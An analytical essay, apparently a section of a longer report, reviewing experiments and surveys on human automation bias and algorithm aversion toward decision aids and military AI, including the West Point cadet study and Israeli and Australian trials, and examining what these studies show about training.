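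The training may have failed to reduce omission errors because nothing prompts people to check when the aid gives no alert. When a wrong instruction appears, someone who remembers the lesson can check it against the gauge. To catch an event the aid has missed, people have to keep glancing at every gauge throughout the flight while also working the joystick. The Berlin students who had seen missed faults watched more closely, so this can be taught, but apparently not by explanation alone.

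Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error. This is discouraging for crews that rely on a second person as a safeguard, as the Manawanui's crew relied on its supervising officer. But the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and the pairs were not trained to challenge each other. The experiment therefore tests whether simply adding a second person helps, not whether practice in something like forceful backup would help.

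### "Cannot be prevented by training or instructions"

In their 2010 review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects both novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

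Neither training nor seeing the aid fail prevented errors in these experiments, if "prevented" means eliminated. After training about bias, Skitka's participants still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Of the students who had seen the aid miss faults, 18% still overlooked the next fault it missed. Of those who had seen it give a wrong diagnosis, 5% followed another wrong one.

If Manzey's statement means that training makes no difference, the experiments contradict it. Seeing a failure reduced the matching error by about three quarters in both of the Berlin experiments that measured this, and explanation reduced commission errors by a third. Manzey is very unlikely to have meant that, since his group had already published some of these results. In 2012 he and his co-authors wrote that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" to automation bias.

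Suppose a service is deciding how to respond to an accident involving an aid that gives 10,000 recommendations a year, ten of them wrong. If operators follow 20% of the wrong ones, the service can expect two bad decisions a year. If training reduces that share to 5%, the service can expect one every two years. That improvement is well worth a few hours in a simulator, but the service still needs other safeguards if a single bad decision can kill a friendly crew.

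The exact percentages are not a reliable guide to how crews would behave on a ship or at a missile battery. Even within the Berlin laboratory, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 75% in groups doing nearly the same task, a spread as large as the effect of the training. Nobody has fully explained this variation. In the experiment with 88 students, participants had to pass a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding before taking part, and perhaps people who know the system well are quicker to see that a diagnosis makes no sense. That would support longer technical training, but the experiments were not designed to compare different lengths of training.

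According to the review, automation bias depends largely on attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention at once, and the errors people make with decision aids involve similar lapses. If so, explaining the bias to operators should help only to a limited extent, because an operator can understand the danger and still be looking elsewhere. A service might gain more from giving operators fewer simultaneous tasks than from giving them another lecture, but none of these training experiments compared the two directly.

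### How long the lesson lasts

Most of these experiments trained and tested people on the same day. In the Berlin study with the longest sessions, people who had seen an early failure were still checking more carefully after two hours, with no sign of decline. In the experiment with a week between training and test, differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. Everyone experienced failures in that test, so the new experience may simply have replaced the old.

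A week is short compared with the intervals in military service, where a sailor may take a course months before joining a ship and then watch a system work properly for a year. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this kind normally develop over months and years, and that laboratory experiments have to compress them into hours. They could not tell how far this had distorted their results.

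The checking habit outlasted the fall in trust, which gives some reason for hope. But the students met about 20 faults in two hours of laboratory work, so they practised often. An operator who sees one alarm a month gets much less practice, and the habit could fade between alarms. A service could test for this by staging an unannounced failure in a simulator three, six and twelve months after the course, using different people each time so that an earlier test did not refresh their memory.

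Operators can also lose their skill at doing the job by hand, which they need to respond to an error once they catch it. In the experiment with 56 students, everyone worked without an aid again at the end. Those who had used the simpler aids kept the cabin more stable than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs for them did slightly worse than at the start. Practice with an automated system apparently doesn't maintain the skills that the system takes over.

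### Do trainees reject good advice?

Seeing automation fail could lead operators to reject correct advice. The experiments provide some reassurance about this risk, but they were designed mainly to count how often people accept wrong advice.

In the experiment with 56 students, those who had been warned still got almost every fault right when the aid was right, so the warning did not noticeably make them reject good diagnoses. In the experiment with 88 students, those who had seen an early failure opened more of the necessary readings than the others, with no detectable increase in the time they took. The results do not include how often they rejected correct diagnoses. Skitka also does not say whether her bias training led people to ignore correct instructions, although the aid was right on 88 events in the task. Her trained participants may have learned to tell good instructions from bad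 ones, or they may have followed fewer of both.

The laboratory task also makes it unusually easy to check the aid. A student who doubts it can open a few readings and find out whether it is right. In the 56-student experiment, people with an aid took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds. An operator who is suspicious but has no time to check can only accept or reject the advice, and will reject some good advice along with the bad. The Gettysburg's crew had more time, but some of the equipment they would have used for checking was faulty.

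Staged failures can also mislead trainees about how often the real machine fails. In the experiment on missed alarms, the aid missed two of ten faults in training. If a real system missed one in 1,000, a trainee who assumed the two rates were the same would expect 200 times too many failures. But if instructors staged failures at the true rate, most trainees would never see one. Instructors could instead tell trainees the true rate, if the service knows it, and mix the staged failures with many cases in which the machine is right and doubting it leads to a bad outcome. The Berlin students were reluctant to act on what they had only heard, which suggests that trainees would need those cases as well as the stated rate.

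## Survey experiments: AI knowledge, the general public and West Point cadets

Two larger studies compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, rather than training people and then testing them as the laboratory researchers had. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. In May 2025, with Laura Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, they gave the same task to 236 cadets training to become Army officers.

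The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as similarly aged members of the public. This is encouraging, given the older claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, but neither study was designed to show what caused the difference.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practiced on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some of the features partly hidden. In the harder rounds, one feature could be hidden completely.

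After participants answered, a supposed teammate usually gave advice. The survey described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

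The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right. Both "tested" and untested AIs were therefore right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants didn't know this, so they could reasonably give some weight to a source that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

### A hump in the curve

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) combined three measures into a score for each participant's "background" in AI. Familiarity meant exposure to the topic, such as hearing about AI from friends or the news. Knowledge was the score on two quiz questions. Experience covered programming, use of applications such as translation websites, and knowing which of those applications involved AI.

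The table shows how often their statistical model predicts that an otherwise average person would change an answer after advice from an AI.

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole background score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures rise and then fall. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little feel able to judge it but don't know where it fails, and those who know a lot can tell when to check its output. If they are right, a little knowledge is the riskiest amount, which is a problem for armed forces because a short course provides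 only that much.

### Is a little knowledge the riskiest amount?

About half of the advice was right, so some of the extra switching at the peak must have corrected errors. Participants identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. If they did equally well in the main rounds, following all of the advice instead of ignoring it would have lowered the average person's accuracy only from 53% to 50%. Relying heavily on an aid that was right 90% of the time would have raised it a great deal.

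Horowitz and Kahn's appendix has some better evidence. For participants who had done badly in practice, they measured the share of answer changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This share rose from around 50% among people with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. People who switched blindly at this task would improve their answer only about half the time, so those with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad. Their knowledge of AI may not be the reason, since people who know about AI may also be more educated or take more care over surveys.

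The position of the peak is also uncertain. The researchers fitted an equation with a squared term, which can produce only one peak or one dip. Their published coefficients put the peak at a background score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 (1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547)). The average participant scored 0.23, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31, so the equation implies that the people most inclined to switch knew more about AI than most adults did. The raw averages put the peak much lower, near the average participant.

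The fall at the far end of the curve is based on very few people. The 16% for the whole background score is the prediction for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary table, the same equation gives about 19%, close to where the curve began. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The survey is decent evidence that people who know nothing about AI are not the ones who defer to it most, but it is much weaker evidence about experts.

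The most important limitation for military training is that nobody in the survey had operated the aircraft aid before. The familiarity question asked about exposure to AI as a topic, with answers ranging from never having heard of it, through hearing about it and closely following the news, to formal education, work and research. Most of these answers describe secondhand knowledge. A Patriot operator becomes familiar with one machine over months of use, and this curve can't predict how that affects reliance.

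### Two hundred and thirty-six cadets

For the later study, Kahn and colleagues recruited cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, so their sample was not limited to students of engineering or computing. They emailed 529 cadets, offering a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

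| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI score (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed answer after advice, in the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer, in the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer when the source was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the source was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
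| "Automation bias" in the easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| "Algorithm aversion" in the easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The trust scores would have been a poor guide to behaviour, because cadets scored slightly higher than the public but changed their answers much less often. Replies to individual questions were more informative. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. Yet cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it, and the overall score combines all these opinions.

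The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not explain why one is about half the other. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would not explain the gap, because it would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%. Perhaps the lower figures count only some kinds of switch. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates, since cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public in both sets.

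Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing (0.085 against 0.046), while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. In the full survey of 9,000, the description of testing did matter, mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. It is sensible to ask how well someone has tested a machine before relying on it. But the description contained no information about how accurate the advice would be in this task, so responding to it could not make the cadets more accurate.

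### What counted as bias and aversion

The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. They counted switching to wrong advice as automation bias. The public did this in 143 of 1,592 rounds and the cadets in 20 of 516.

These totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, since 702 people × 5 rounds × 45% with an AI is about 1,580. The rates of 9.0% and 3.9% therefore understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For the wrong-advice rounds alone, the paper's model gives 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets' rate is still less than half the public's, but it is uncertain because it is based on only 20 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

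The aversion figures are harder to believe. If about half of the public's 1,592 rounds contained correct advice, 718 refusals would mean that people rejected about 90% of it. The count probably includes rounds in which participants were already right and kept their answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and kept that answer after seeing that the AI agreed would then count as "averse". Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

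They nevertheless conclude that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not make them readier to accept correct advice. This doesn't follow, because cadets were better at recognising aircraft and so probably had fewer wrong answers to correct. If they had accepted corrections only as readily as the public did, they would have switched to correct advice less often, and their "aversion" rate would have been higher. The rate was about the same, which hints that cadets accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed, though the numbers are too small to support a stronger conclusion.

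The same reasoning strengthens the result on automation bias. Wrong advice can only mislead people who were right to begin with. Cadets were probably right more often, so they had more opportunities to make this error, yet they made it less often.

To show whether cadets had learned to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice or only to distrust it, the researchers would need to report what share of its right and wrong corrections each group accepted when it disagreed with a participant's first answer. They already have the data to do this.

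### Did a military education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest it did, but say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and making decisions in war, and says every cadet learns to work with AI responsibly. Its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to care about using them well.

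Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the study. The study could not have shown that training has this effect, because the researchers neither tested cadets before and after a course nor assigned some to AI instruction and others to none. Horowitz more cautiously told the same outlet that the results suggest such training "could be effective".

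One rival explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. People who can recognise an enemy wing tip have little need for advice, good or bad. In the 2022 survey, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong. The cadets did much better in practice, possibly because of training in recognising military equipment, better eyesight or more effort, none of which would make them better judges of AI.

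The researchers tried to account for this with a regression on the wrong-advice rounds that adjusted for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Cadets still had about 60% lower odds of following the wrong advice, and the practice score made no detectable difference.

But five practice aircraft are a crude test of skill. Someone who is right 77% of the time in the long run will get three or fewer correct about a third of the time, and someone who guesses will get four or five correct nearly a fifth of the time. Adjusting for this score therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and some of the rest will look like an effect of West Point.

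The regression also counts against the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The regression looked only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a hump. But the hump doesn't help much either. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets past its peak, where reliance is falling, and the raw averages from 2022 agree. The fitted equation peaks at 0.42, almost exactly the average cadet's score of 0.41, and would make cadets among the most inclined to switch. (The later study weighted the score differently, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.)

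The two groups also answered in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. By 2025, many people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft had not changed and that recognising them takes no knowledge of technology. They also doubt that the average person had learned much about AI since 2022, especially outside the United States. They argue that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training.

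The reply about the aircraft seems right, but it concerns the ability to do the task, and the worry is about attitudes to advice. They may be right to doubt how much people had learned, though they accept that greater exposure since 2022 "undoubtedly" raised the cadets' AI scores. Calling training the most important difference assumes what the comparison was supposed to test.

West Point also selects its students, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The public sample came from nine countries, including China and Russia, so if it was evenly split among them, only about 78 of the 702 respondents were American. It was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male. The matching covered age and university attendance, but not school grades, nationality or the wish to join an army.

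Inattention could also matter. Someone who clicks at random before and after the advice will switch from a right answer to a wrong one in a quarter of the wrong-advice rounds, and the study would record each switch as automation bias. The public's practice score of 52% raises the question of how many people did this. But to explain the whole gap, about three in five members of the public would have had to click at random while the rest behaved like cadets. That seems too many, so inattention probably explains at most part of the gap.

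It's quite likely that these cadets were less prone to follow a wrong AI in this task, but it is much less clear that courses on AI were the reason. West Point could find out by teaching a randomly chosen half of a year group about AI in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and giving everyone the aircraft task at Christmas. Testing new cadets in the week they arrive would be cheaper, and would show how much of the difference existed before they came to West Point.

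### Soldiers, trainee officers and war colleges

Cadets are not yet officers, and friendly-or-enemy puzzles are very different from the work of a targeting cell. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real use. It describes two experiments on how 2,015 Israeli military personnel responded to a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The abstract, reprinted on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

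Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI. The difference disappeared once they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

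A preference for human sources counts as aversion only if the AI's recommendations deserved as much trust as the officers' did. People may reasonably want more evidence before approving a strike that could kill many civilians. The extra information improved participants' reliance on the AI if it helped them approve sound recommendations and reject unsound ones, but it may only have persuaded them to approve more recommendations of both kinds.

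The result also appears to conflict with some accounts of the war in Gaza. A commenter on Schneier's blog quotes a passage from the paper about reports that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, the operators may have been following policy, whatever they thought of the system. An experiment that measures individuals' own judgement would not detect over-reliance that results from policy.

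Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that trainee officers barely used the AI. They showed 81 Australian trainees short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a remote gun with a computer mouse and had to decide whether to shoot. They were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels, like those of real image-recognition software, that named what the stranger was carrying or wearing. In some of the labelled films, the labels were wrong.

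The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and his colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. With 81 people watching 12 films each, the experiment could easily have missed a change of about five percentage points. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it fits the cadets, who were good at recognising aircraft and seldom changed their minds. People who can see for themselves don't need to decide whether to trust the machine, whereas the sailors on the Gettysburg had to because they were looking at symbols on a screen.

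Studies of more senior officers have mostly measured stated trust rather than reliance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate imaginary systems whose features vary randomly. Officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left humans some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko cites a 2025 study that found broadly similar considerations among senior British officers.

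*Trust but Verify*, a related article from the Modern War Institute, reports that American officers questioned the merits of working with AI in a war against a near-equal opponent. These attitudes sound sensible and contradict the view that officers accept whatever a computer tells them, but the officers were rating descriptions of systems, not using one.

### What governments have asked for

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls for training to help people make judgements suited to the situation and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Neither passage mentions the opposite error of rejecting good advice, or how a state would know whether its training had worked.

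Armed forces are relying on fewer people to identify more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI-based system called Maven to identify targets about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. With fewer people doing this work, each person's habits of checking the system's output matter much more.

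West Point's AI instruction is one example of what carrying out the Declaration might look like. The academy says its instruction progresses from basic concepts to applied expertise, which at least aims to take cadets beyond the small amount of knowledge that worried Horowitz and Kahn. But Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The people operating a targeting system may well be enlisted soldiers or mid-career officers who left school before such instruction existed. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training for operators, commanders and technical staff.

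Commanders need training because they set the rules that operators follow. Kahn and colleagues note that even if no operator is biased, an army can over-rely on AI by ordering operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The Army did something close to this with Patriot. A course for operators would not correct such an order, though it might help them understand why the order was bad.

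Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage these risks because they control their own equipment testing, procedures and training. She thinks that simply requiring a human to be involved creates a false sense of security, and that human control can sometimes make things worse. For example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer flies the launch more safely, though the pilots still monitor it and remain responsible.

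An instructor can teach this form of trust as a rule. The rule is good because the Navy knows from long experience that the computer does this job better than its pilots. To write a similar rule for a targeting aid, an armed force would first have to find out when the aid is more accurate than the people using it.
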